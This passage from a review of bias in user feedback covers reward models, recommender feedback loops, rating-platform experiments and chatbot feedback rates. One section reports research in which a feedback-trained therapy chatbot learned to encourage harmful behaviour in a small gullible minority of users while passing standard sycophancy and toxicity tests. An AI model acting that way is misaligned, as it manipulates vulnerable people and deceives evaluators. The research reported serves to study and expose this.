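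The most important test used mismatched comparisons, in which a user with one aim judges answers to the other kind of prompt. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Link a | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
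| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

The Adversarial model did best as long as the training data contained some mismatched comparisons. When there were none, all three models scored just below 55%, and the more elaborate designs did slightly worse than the simple one. If people concerned with harm have judged only provocative prompts, they may want caution everywhere or only when a prompt is dangerous. The data fit both explanations equally well, so changing the network cannot show which is true.

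Accuracy on matched comparisons rose as the link grew stronger. A developer who tests a reward model on held-out data from its own logs would therefore see good results when the model is worst at predicting how one group would judge another group's prompts.

The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The mismatched labels came from GPT-3.5 and the matched ones from people, so some of the gap may reflect the change of judge. Even when GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the human raters, it agreed with them only 63% of the time. The researchers also trained only small networks on top of a fixed language model, and a larger system might generalise better. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports better accuracy from a newer design, but still describes recovering true causes from purely observational preference data as a general open challenge.

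### Which prompts new users need to judge

New users who write their own prompts add new prompts as well as new judgments. If each group writes only its own kind of prompt, no comparison shows one group judging another's kind, whether the dataset has 30,000 comparisons or 300,000. Recruiting a missing group has the same limitation. Suppose the pool has only users who care about helpfulness, and the developer enrols people who care about harm. Their feedback shows how they judge the prompts they write, which is useful in itself, but not how they judge everyone else's. To learn that, the developer needs them to judge prompts that people like them would not normally write. The problem arises in practice, since even among PRISM's recruited participants some groups raised certain topics more often than others.

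Reassigning a small number of prompts may improve accuracy substantially. At a = 0.9, only 3,000 of the 30,000 comparisons were mismatched, yet the Adversarial model recovered about half of the accuracy it had lost between a = 0.5 and a = 1. The Base model recovered only a fifth, so the benefit depends on the model's design as well as the data.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard random assignment of prompts and answers across a representative population as the ideal. Zhang and colleagues' survey came close by drawing each participant's prompts at random from a common list. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, used fixed prompts on a smaller scale. They approached 200 adults on a campus in Bangalore, from kitchen staff to engineers, and showed them prepared chats about a cold, a child's diarrhoea and a headache.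 In the first phase, most of the 100 participants preferred a chatbot that recommended common but unnecessary treatments, such as antibiotics for the cold, to one that followed medical guidelines. An ordinary chat log would have included only people who ask a chatbot such questions. Because this was a convenience sample, it cannot show how common the preference is in India.

A user assigned someone else's prompt may have no real preference between the answers. Someone with no interest in stroke treatment, for example, may pick the tidier of two answers about stents. They also can't tell which answer is correct. Random assignment removes the confounding but may weaken consistency, so a developer may want to reassign only prompts that the new judges can understand and might care about.

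Even perfect assignment would reveal only how many people prefer each answer, not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Leaving it out spares the majority a small annoyance but could leave a poorer student unable to afford college. Suppose half of all users gain 3 units of benefit from an answer and the other half lose 1, for an average gain of 1. If instead half gained 1 and half lost 3, the average would be a loss of 1. The votes would split evenly in both cases, so no number of comparisons could distinguish them.

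### Aims that the log does not record

The reward models in the helpful/harmless experiment were given each user's aim, which real chat logs seldom record. In the expert example, 75% of votes favour the technical answer, but a log that omits users' professions would look the same if every user, expert or not, had a 75% chance of choosing it.

Developers can sometimes detect that their data omits something that affects people's judgments. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, then calculated how much of the variation in scores the text explained. For one version of the method, the text explained 89% of the variation on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The drop indicates that people were judging by different standards, but not who held which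 standard or how they would judge prompts they never saw.

A theoretical result on a related problem suggests that watching users for longer may not be enough to detect bias in their judgments. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a person who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from each success or failure, while an observer sees only the choices. If the person mistakes half of all failures for successes, options that succeed 60% and 40% of the time will seem to succeed 80% and 70% of the time. An unbiased person whose options really succeed at those higher rates would behave in exactly the same way, so the observer could never tell the two apart.

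Intervening can help an observer detect a bias that grows with the person's confidence, as confirmation bias does. If the observer makes a favoured option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person abandons it, while a biased person discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. This test can fail if the bias stays constant. Hidden aims differ from misperception, but in both cases the observer may need to change what people see.

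Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend several such changes to how developers collect feedback. A developer could generate two answers that differ in only one respect, such as the amount of jargon, and show them to different kinds of users. It could also ask people why they chose an answer. If an expert writes "gives the exact dosage" and a parent writes "I understood it", the developer learns what each was looking for, which it couldn't tell from their votes alone.

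Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested the use of written reasons. Their method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when the test data differed from the training data. But people in that setting judged the behaviour of agents and gave reasons such as "avoids collisions". Chatbot users may find their reasons harder to put into words. Asking for reasons also brings back self-selection. Wu and colleagues' clinicians could explain their choices in an optional text box, but did so for fewer than one in ten.

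## Simulations of systems retrained on their own feedback

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained each reward model once, on a fixed dataset. A deployed system goes through many rounds of feedback and retraining, and each new version determines what users see next. Researchers often study this loop in simulations, where they know the users' true preferences and can compare them with what the system learns. But they also have to invent the rules for how the simulated users choose, and the results depend partly on those rules.

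### Recommendations that make users more alike

Chaney and colleagues presented their simulations of recommendation systems in 2018. Each simulated community has 100 users and a catalogue that gains ten new items at every step. At each step, every user picks one item they have not picked before. They choose the item with the highest score:

score = known utility × rank^(−0.8)

Utility is an item's actual value to the user, and known utility is the part the user can judge in advance, which averages 98% of the total. An item's score is its known utility multiplied by a factor that depends on its rank in the recommended list. This factor is 1 for the top item, 0.57 for the second and 0.16 for the tenth. If the top film has a known utility of 0.3 and the second has 0.5, their scores are 0.30 and 0.29. The user therefore watches the film they expect to like less, and the system records the choice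 as evidence of their taste.

The simulations compared six ways of ordering the list:

- Popularity puts the items that most users have picked first.
- Content filtering matches the attributes of items to each user's profile.
- Social filtering recommends what a user's contacts have picked.
- Matrix factorisation uses everyone's past choices to estimate a few hidden dimensions of taste.
- Random ordering ignores preferences.
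- Ideal ordering uses the true utilities, which no real system knows.

In one version, the system collected data for 50 steps, trained once and ran for another 50. In the other, it collected data for ten steps and then retrained at each of the remaining 90. The researchers ran each simulation with ten random seeds, which set the chance events, and averaged the results.

The researchers measured how alike two users' choices were with the Jaccard index, the number of items both users picked divided by the number that at least one of them picked. If two users each picked ten items and had four in common, the index is 4/16 = 0.25. Some similarity is desirable because people with similar tastes should like the same things, so the researchers subtracted the index those users would have had under ideal recommendations. If the two users would have had only two items in common under ideal recommendations,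 that index is 2/18 = 0.11, and the excess is 0.14.

After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the excess soon disappeared. With repeated training, every algorithm except random ordering made users more alike than their preferences warranted. The excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users who lost the most utility relative to the ideal also tended to have the most excess similarity. This may be because the algorithms described unusual tastes poorly and steered people with those tastes towards other users' choices.

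The result for similar users depends on how Chaney and colleagues paired them, which was to match each user with the one whose profile in the algorithm was closest. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021), a critique of such studies, matched users by their true preferences instead and no longer found that every algorithm made users more alike than the ideal one did. If an algorithm wrongly gives two people similar profiles, it will show them similar items, and their overlap counts as excess similarity under the original measure. But Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which avoids this problem, and still found excess similarity across the community. It was greatest for the popularity algorithm and least for content filtering.

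The results also depend on the discount for rank. Without it, users would pick their favourite item wherever it appeared, and recommendations would have no effect. Chaney and colleagues report that their results held for other versions of the discount, but they did not vary the number of users. The popularity algorithm would give everyone the same list even with 100,000 users, while matrix factorisation might learn individual tastes better from more data.

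### Why held-out tests favour the existing algorithm

Developers often test a new algorithm by hiding some of the logged choices and checking how well it predicts them. Chaney and colleagues warn that these tests favour algorithms similar to the one that produced the log.

Suppose a service shows film A at the top of everyone's page and puts film B where few people will see it. Out of 100 users, 40 watch A and 5 find and watch B. If the service had shown both films equally prominently, 60 would have chosen B. A developer tests two algorithms on the log of what users watched. One recommends A to everyone and gets 40 correct predictions. The other recommends B and gets 5, although more users would have been happy with it. With ten times as many users, the counts would be 400 and 50, and the worse algorithm would still score higher.

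Public research data can have the same problem. Many researchers use datasets from the film site MovieLens, which recommends films based on the choices of similar users, so new algorithms that work this way will probably do well on its data. Held-out comparisons for a chatbot have a similar limit, because they contain only the kinds of answers its current models write.

### Popularity that depends on chance

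If a system learns mainly from what it has already recommended, early chance events can have lasting effects. Burghardt and Lerman (2022), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, studied this with 4,000 simulated users and 200 items. A "teacher" model contains the true probability that each user will accept each item. A "student" model, which makes the recommendations, estimates these probabilities from users' choices. It starts with data on 800 of the 800,000 possible user-item pairs. At each step it recommends one item to every user, records who accepts, and retrains.

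Users sometimes accept an item for reasons unrelated to its qualities. The simulation represents this with a number β between 0 and 1:

chance of accepting = β + (1 − β) × match

"Match" is how well an item suits the user. At β = 0, a user is four times as likely to accept an item with a match of 0.4 as one with a match of 0.1. At β = 0.4, the chances of acceptance are 64% and 46%, so each choice is much weaker evidence of the user's taste.

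When the student always recommended the item it rated highest for each user, the same item could become very popular in one run and unpopular in another. The researchers compared runs after 100 steps, when the system had made half of all possible recommendations. The higher β was, the less an item's popularity in one run resembled its popularity in other runs or its true appeal.

Occasionally recommending a random item made popularity more consistent between runs and closer to true appeal. It also cut the student's prediction error to a small fraction of what it had been. In the main simulations, users accepted more items overall, because the better predictions more than made up for the random recommendations. This increase was very small when β varied widely between users and items.

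The improvement came with the same 4,000 users and the same number of responses. Only the items they saw had changed. Random recommendations provided some of the overlap that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's theory requires. But random items may also be poor or harmful, and a chatbot has no fixed catalogue to draw them from.

### How a majority preference can take over a language model

With language models, users' choices affect what the next version writes as well as what it shows. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this loop in which a generative model produces several candidates, a user picks one, and the next version trains on the picked candidates.

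Consider the simplest case, with two candidates and two styles of answer. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are chatty, and let q be the probability that a user shown one of each picks the chatty one. The share of chatty answers in the next version is

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

The first term covers cases where both candidates are chatty, so the user cannot choose a plain one. The second covers cases where one is chatty and the other is plain. Suppose the feedback pool is representative, 60% of people prefer chatty answers, and half of the model's answers are chatty at first. The chatty share rises to 55% after one round and 89% after ten, and eventually approaches 100%. Preference bias is zero in every round, yet the 40% who prefer plain answers end up with almost none. Enrolling more people would not change this, because the pool already matches the population.

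Mixing in data from outside the loop can prevent this. If half of each round's training data comes from a fixed collection with equal numbers of chatty and plain answers, the chatty share settles at 55%.

This example assumes that preferences stay fixed, as most earlier models of the loop did. Wei and colleagues let users' preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. A style that starts with a large enough lead can then take over because people get used to it, and which style wins can depend on the starting point. With enough outside data, the system reaches the same end point wherever it starts. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) proves that no process of repeated selection based on Bradley–Terry choices can simultaneously preserve diversity, give the model's owner and its users equal influence, and make the outcome independent of the starting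 point.

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) report in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that more human selection can be harmful when models train on each other's output. Training an isolated model on a larger share of human-selected data brings it closer to its users' preferences. But when two models serve users with different tastes, selection for the first model's users also changes the data the second model learns from, and the second model's output then becomes training data for the first. Under some conditions, this leaves the first model further from what its own users want.

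### A small share of users who reward harmful answers

In the chatty example, the model cannot tell users apart, so it learns what the majority prefers. A model that can tell them apart may learn to behave differently with a small minority. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot about something harmful they were tempted to do. When all the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds of training to encourage the harmful behaviour, although it had started from a model with safety training.

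The researchers then reduced the share of users who rewarded encouragement to as little as 2%. The chatbot still learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart using clues in the background information that came with each conversation. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share fell.

The other 98% do not prevent this if the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. Suppose that out of 100 users, 98 give a thumbs-up only to sound advice and 2 only to encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 thumbs-up, but giving encouragement to the 2 and sound advice to the rest earns all 100. Adding thousands more users who reward sound advice would make the harmful cases rarer overall but would not remove the incentive to produce them.

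The harmful behaviour did not show up on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, where the model trained with 2% of such users scored the same as the original. In a version where every user rewarded encouragement, adding safety examples did little to reduce the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data.

Language models wrote these users' backgrounds and simulated their ratings, so the experiment cannot show how common such feedback is among real people. The two groups' backgrounds also differed clearly, with one group dependent on the chatbot and easily persuaded, and the other independent. The researchers still found the same effect when they did not tell the model that the first group was gullible, but clues about users in real conversations may be weaker or less consistent.

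### Changing the size and mix of the pool

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, varied both the number of simulated users and their politics. They trained two copies of the same language model on preferences derived from American survey answers. The simulated users were 90% Democrats for one copy and 90% Republicans for the other. The researchers then counted how often the copies chose different answers to new survey questions.

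They first added more simulated users of the same kind. With 10, 20 and 50 users per question, the copies differed on 20.6%, 26.9% and 32.9% of questions. Simulated users from the same party, Democratic or Republican, all ranked answers the same way, so additional users mostly repeated the same feedback and gave each copy more training on it.

Next, the researchers kept the number of users at 20 per question and replaced some of each copy's users with people drawn from the whole survey population.

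| Users drawn from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The researchers ran each condition only once, with a small model. The condition with 20 users, none of them from the whole population, appears in both experiments, with results of 26.9% and 31.9%, so differences of about 5 points may be due to chance. The effect of adding more users of the same kind is therefore uncertain, but the effect of changing the mix is much too large to be due to chance. That effect shows that the two copies became more similar to each other, but not how closely either matched the whole population's preferences.

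Törnberg and colleagues also simulated a loop in which 5,000 users with fixed political views chose among four AI models. Users tended to choose models close to their own views, and each model then moved towards the average view of its users, with a weaker pull back to the centre:

new position = position + 0.05 × (users' average − position) − 0.01 × position

With these numbers, a model keeps moving away from the centre as long as its users' average is more than 1.2 times as far from the centre as the model is. Small initial differences between models grew, and their audiences separated. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among users before updating the models, most of this divergence disappeared, although the same 5,000 people had given the same feedback.

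The divergence depends on how much users care about a model's politics. The main simulation set this sensitivity near the top of the range estimated from an experiment with people. The initial differences did not grow when users were less sensitive or the pull to the centre was stronger.

The mix of users in a pool can also change during the loop, since people who get poor answers may stop using a product. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated this with language models that continue news articles. They started with 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles and reduced the left-leaning share each round. When one model trained on its own continuations, the right-leaning share of its output rose from 56% to 71% over three rounds. When it trained on real articles with the same changing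 mix, that share rose only to 60%. This suggests that most of the increase came from the model learning from its own writing, so keeping the left-leaning group in the pool would have prevented only part of it. However, the left-leaning share fell on a fixed schedule, not in response to the quality of the answers.

None of these simulations adds new users to a feedback loop that is already running and then compares the resulting model with the preferences of a target population. That would be the most direct test of whether a wider pool of users corrects the skew.

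### When more users make a false belief more likely

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the loop and does include the number of users in its main result. In the model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person collects evidence and tells an AI system what they believe. The system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result back. People treat this report as independent information, although it contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The next report includes the double-counted evidence.

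Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight that the system gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the system's report. The group becomes locked into a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

If both weights are 0.05, the left side is 0.75 with 300 users, and their estimates approach the truth. With 500 users it is 1.25, and they become increasingly confident in a wrong answer. The larger group does worse even though each additional user brings new evidence.

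This conclusion depends on the weights staying the same as the group grows. If the system averages users' beliefs, each user's weight is inversely proportional to the size of the group, so the number of users cancels out of the formula. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

They also ran a simulation in which beliefs were written statements. A language model played 100 people with different opinions on four topics from an online debate forum, such as population decline. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised the whole group's views, and on every topic they converged near one end of the range of opinion. Some convergence was to be expected, because the researchers had told the simulated people to regard the authority as an expert and had set how much each of them trusted it. The simulated people also received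 no new evidence from outside the group that might have changed their minds. Real chat logs gave more mixed evidence of declining diversity.

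## Field experiments on rating platforms

Simulated users behave as researchers program them to, but sites where people rate music, employers and holiday lets provide evidence from real users. Some studies changed what people rated and others changed who did the rating. Both kinds compared the results with ordinary ratings.

### Ratings of randomly chosen songs

Users of Yahoo!'s LaunchCast internet radio service could give the current song one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what their station played later. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes a study from August and September 2006 in which the researchers asked users to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000. Each song came with a 30-second clip. The study had 35,786 participants, and the main analysis covered 5,400 who had already rated at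 least ten songs on LaunchCast. The researchers could compare these users' ratings of the random songs with the ratings they had chosen to give while using the service.

Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs. About 1,700 of the random ratings were for songs that the same person had already rated on the radio, and the two ratings agreed well, so the difference was not due to people becoming stricter.

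The researchers also asked participants how often they rated the songs they heard. For songs they loved, 94% answered "very often". For songs they hated it was 78%, and for songs they felt neutral about it was 37%. These answers suggest that the radio's records should have contained plenty of one-star ratings. But when the researchers used the random ratings to estimate how likely a user was to have rated a song on the list, they found a very different pattern:

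| Stars the user would give | Chance that the radio had their rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

People were 16 times as likely to have rated a song they would give five stars as a song they would give one star. If they described their habits accurately, most of that gap arose because their stations rarely played songs they would hate. The ratings therefore depend on which songs the stations' algorithm played as well as which songs people chose to rate.

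Suppose a fifth of LaunchCast's users would give a song one star, a fifth would give it two, and so on up to five. Its true average would be 3.0, but at the rates in the table, its recorded average would be 4.4, and two-thirds of its ratings would be five stars.

The study randomised the songs, but participants chose to take part by clicking a link in the radio player. The main analysis left out anyone who had rated fewer than ten songs, and the list included only songs with at least 500 existing ratings. The results therefore describe how active raters felt about fairly well-known music.

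### What a few random ratings did for a recommender

Marlin and colleagues then trained a recommender on about 218,000 ratings that 10,000 users gave to songs they chose themselves, and tested it on 50,000 ratings that half of those users gave to randomly chosen songs. The recommender grouped users with similar tastes and predicted how many stars each would give a song. When it did not account for how users chose which songs to rate, its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. With more groups, it fit the ratings of self-chosen songs better but predicted ratings of random songs slightly worse, because the ratings it was fitting were skewed.

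A second version used the chances in the table above, which the researchers had estimated from another 400 participants. This let it learn from missing ratings as well. Since people are more likely to rate songs they love, an unrated song is slightly less likely to be a favourite. One missing rating provides very little information, but 10,000 users and 1,000 songs leave almost 10 million of them. The average error fell by about 40%, to 0.71 stars, with no additional ratings in the training set.

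The random ratings were essential to this result. When the recommender learned the chances itself, with the researchers' estimates only as a guide, it still beat the first version but fell well short of 0.71. It tended to predict that almost every missing rating would have been two stars. The self-chosen ratings could not rule this out, since they contain no information about how people felt about the songs they left unrated.

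In a later analysis of the same data, *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) reports that recommenders trained on the random ratings had lower errors than those trained on the self-chosen ones, even though there were far fewer random ratings. The researchers tested each recommender on the kind of ratings it had trained on, and the random ratings may simply have been easier to predict. The comparison therefore does not show which kind of data produces the better recommender.

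### Random videos in an ordinary feed

*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, whose users, unlike the Yahoo! participants, did not know they were in a study. For about two weeks in April and May 2022, whenever the app prepared a list of videos for a selected user, it had a fixed chance of replacing one video with another drawn at random from a set of 7,583. The dataset contains almost 1.2 million of these random showings to 27,285 people, an average of 43 each. It also contains 322 million ordinary recommendations to the same people over a month.

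The app recorded twelve kinds of reaction, including likes, follows and viewing time. Viewing time is especially useful because it does not depend on a decision to give feedback. If someone swipes away a random cookery video after two seconds, the app records that without them pressing a button. Inserting random videos removes the skew in what people see, but likes are still skewed because they come only from people who choose to press the button.

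The experiment began with more than 200,000 randomly selected users, but Gao and colleagues kept only those who had seen at least ten random videos. Since each list had the same chance of including a random video, the people they kept were probably heavier users than average. Gao and colleagues intended the dataset for testing recommenders and did not report whether training a recommender on the random videos improved it.

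Showing videos at random also means that some will bore people. On Kuaishou, the random videos were a small fraction of what these users watched.

### Employer reviews with and without a prompt

The song and video studies changed what existing users rated. In other studies, researchers have tried to get ratings from people who would otherwise not have given any.

Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, has a "give-to-get" policy. After viewing three items, such as salary reports or reviews, a visitor has to contribute something before seeing more. In *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews*, Marinescu, Klein and colleagues (2018) compared reviews posted in response to this requirement with unprompted reviews. The sample had 188,623 American reviews from 2013 to 2016.

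The unprompted reviews were more extreme. One-star ratings made up 8.3% of them and five-star ratings 30.9%, compared with 6.4% and 26.2% of the prompted reviews. The differences shrank only slightly when the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as the reviewer's age and education and the employer's size. The additional one-star and five-star ratings nearly cancelled out, so the two averages differed by only 0.02 stars, and a developer who checked only the average would have missed the skew.

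Using prompted reviews also changed how industries ranked. Consulting ranked above advertising and marketing in the prompted reviews but below it in the unprompted ones. Someone choosing between the two fields could be misled, but Marinescu and colleagues did not measure which jobs people chose. Some of the changes in rank may be due to chance. The ranking included industries with as few as 500 prompted reviews. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one star, the average of 500 has a standard error of about 0.04 stars, which is enough to swap two industries with similar scores.

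The difference between the two sets of reviews is only a rough measure of self-selection. Glassdoor did not choose at random who faced the demand, and people who view several salary pages may be unhappy at work or about to change jobs. They could also satisfy the policy by reporting a salary instead of writing a review. Some people whose reviews counted as unprompted may have seen the demand on an earlier visit.

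### An experiment with compulsory reviews

Marinescu and colleagues measured self-selection directly in a randomised experiment with 639 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. All had a main job elsewhere. Some had to review their employer to receive the study's 20-cent payment, and nobody refused. Others could decline and still be paid. Two-thirds of those given a choice and no further incentive wrote a review. Their reviews averaged about 3.4 stars, compared with 4.0 for the compulsory reviews.

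Self-selection therefore made these ratings too negative, but Glassdoor's unprompted reviews were slightly more positive than its prompted ones. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that some employers encourage staff to post good reviews on Glassdoor, which employers could not do in the experiment. A developer cannot assume that users who don't respond are happier or unhappier than those who do.

Readers cannot easily correct for this skew themselves. *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, a later version of the paper by Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, describes a survey of 101 people who correctly expected employees with very good or very bad experiences to review more often. But knowing this does not tell a reader whether a particular employer's average is too high or too low.

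Other participants in the experiment received incentives to write a review. An extra 15 cents raised the share who chose to write one from 67% to 84%, but an extra 5 cents had no clear effect. A reminder that reviews help other people raised the share to 82%, although this increase could be due to chance.

With the 15-cent bonus, voluntary ratings were still 0.3 stars lower on average than the compulsory ratings of people offered no incentive, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Marinescu and colleagues conclude that the bonus reduced the bias. However, with about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 0.3 stars.

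The reminder brought the voluntary average very close to the compulsory one, but only because two effects cancelled out. It made people rate their employers more harshly, even when reviewing was compulsory, but it also persuaded more people with good opinions of them to respond. An incentive can change both the ratings people give and which people respond, and a developer who looks only at the final average cannot separate the two effects.

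### Paying for reviews on Airbnb

The Airbnb experiment was much larger and also followed what happened after the reviews appeared. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, analysed data from April 2014 to May 2016 on about 655,000 homes that had received a booking but no review. If a guest had not written a review about eight or nine days after leaving, Airbnb sent an email. For a randomly chosen half of the homes, the email offered a $25 coupon in return for a review, and for the rest it was only a reminder.

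The coupon raised the share of these guests who wrote a review from 24% to 37%, and the average rating fell from 4.48 to 4.41 stars. Subtracting one group's results from the other's gives the ratings of the extra reviews, provided the coupon did not change the reviews of guests who would have written one anyway.

| Rating | Reviews after a reminder | Extra reviews from the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 2% | 2% |
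| 2 stars | 2% | 2% |
| 3 stars | 6% | 11% |
| 4 stars | 28% | 36% |
| 5 stars | 63% | 49% |

The extra reviews averaged 4.3 stars. Nearly half gave five stars, but three- and four-star ratings were more common than in the reviews that followed a reminder. Very bad ratings were about equally rare in both groups. As on Glassdoor, the incentive brought in more moderate opinions.

The coupon got Airbnb reviews from more of its guests, but the new reviewers were also a skewed group. About 63% of the guests offered the coupon still did not write a review, and those who had complained to Airbnb about their stay were less likely to write one than those who had not. The coupon also appealed more to people on a budget. Reviewed trips in the coupon group cost about 5% less than those in the other group.

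### Whether the extra reviews helped later guests

Over the next 120 days, homes in the coupon group received about 1% more bookings, but the stays were about 1% shorter. Total nights sold and revenue did not change detectably.

Guests' choices did not improve either, and may have become slightly worse. Complaint rates were the same in both groups. But guests who later stayed in homes from the coupon group spent an average of 5.51 nights in Airbnb homes over the following year, compared with 5.59 for guests of the other homes. The difference is small but remained statistically significant after Fradkin and Holtz adjusted for guest and trip types.

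Fradkin and Holtz suggest that paid-for ratings were more inflated, even though they were lower on average. A guest who had a mediocre stay and would normally say nothing might give four stars out of politeness if offered a coupon. This lowers the home's average if its other ratings are fives, but makes the stay look better than it was. In the data, when a home's first review was five stars, its next rating averaged 0.02 stars lower if that first review came from the coupon group rather than the other group. Fradkin and Holtz advise caution about this comparison because homes that receive five stars may differ in other ways.

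The extra reviews made so little difference to demand for several reasons. Most homes soon received reviews from other guests, so the coupon brought the typical first review forward by only six days. Airbnb also showed no star rating until a home had three, and then rounded the average to the nearest half star. For example, ratings of 4, 5 and 5 average 4.67, and ratings of 3, 5 and 5 average 4.33, but the page would show 4.5 for both. Finally, even a popular home can take only one booking for each night.

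The experiment tested one extra review at a time. A programme that paid for many reviews of each home, or focused on guests who had complained, might have had a larger effect.

### Applying the results to chatbots

A chatbot company could adapt Kuaishou's method by occasionally replacing one candidate response with an answer its model would rarely give. It would have to randomise something narrow, such as whether a reply to a bereaved user mentions faith, because a random answer to a question about a split sauce is useless, whereas a viewer might still enjoy a random video.

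The Yahoo! study suggests that a small amount of such data could be valuable, since random ratings from 400 people greatly improved a recommender trained on the ratings of 10,000. But that correction assumed that the chance of a user rating a song depended only on how much the user liked it. Whether chatbot users give feedback also depends on the topic and the stage of the conversation, as the hearts users gave to farewells show. Estimating how the chance of feedback varies with all of these factors would take more random data.

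Incentives would probably attract particular kinds of chatbot users too. If a company offered free messages to users who rated responses, it would get more ratings from people on free plans who keep reaching their limits. An accountant whose firm pays for her subscription would have little reason to take part.

Neither the Glassdoor study nor the Airbnb experiment trained a system on the additional ratings, and making star ratings less extreme has no exact equivalent when people choose between two answers, because each vote counts the same however strongly the user feels. Suppose 100 users with strong opinions split 70 to 30 in favour of answer A. The company then persuades 100 silent users to vote, and because they have little preference, they split 50 to 50. A's share falls from 70% to 60%, and its reward advantage in a Bradley–Terry fit falls from 0.85 to 0.41. The new share may describe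 the population better, but A still gets the higher reward, so a model trained to maximise that reward will still favour it. The silent users would change the winner only if enough of them preferred B.

The biggest difference is that ratings do not change a flat the way they change a chatbot. In *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021), an earlier version of their paper, Fradkin and Holtz found that hosts in the coupon group did not change the number of photos or the length of the description on their pages. If the first guest overrates a damp flat, the next guest stays in the same flat and can correct the rating. But if users overrate flattering answers, the company trains a more flattering model, and the next users rate that model's answers. They may never correct the original mistake, because they no longer see the old model's less flattering answers.

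Airbnb's averaging and rounding also hid small differences, so a fall of 0.07 stars would rarely change what a guest saw on a home's page. With chatbots, a small shift in a close vote can change which answer the training favours.

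## Evidence from deployed chatbots

Companies that run chatbots have records of how real users react to answers to their own requests. These records cover far more people than any experiment, but they include only the reactions that the product allows and users choose to give.

### How often users respond, and in which direction

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's developers use. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, a random sample of 372 regular users sent it about 36,000 messages. They pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 (0.6%) of the answers.

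Developers have little reason to interrupt their work to press a feedback button, but their next message often shows what they thought of the last answer. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of these follow-up messages. About 7% of all messages were negative ("this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!") and about 1% were positive. This gave the researchers 13 times as many reactions as the buttons did, but the reactions were less reliable than button presses. The model's labels matched the researchers' own on 75% of a sample they labelled by hand.

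Complaints also outnumber praise in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 of these conversations for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and dissatisfaction, such as a request to redo the answer. GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447. The real imbalance is probably larger, because in 50 conversations that people also labelled, GPT-4 identified 74% of the satisfied messages but only 48% of the dissatisfied ones.

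| System | Reaction | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of answers |
| Google's coding assistant | Negative follow-up | about 7% of messages |
| Google's coding assistant | Positive follow-up | about 1% of messages |
| ChatGPT, in WildChat | Sign of dissatisfaction | 9% of conversations |
| ChatGPT, in WildChat | Sign of satisfaction | 4% of conversations |
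| Meta's chatbot | Heart | about 0.1% of messages |

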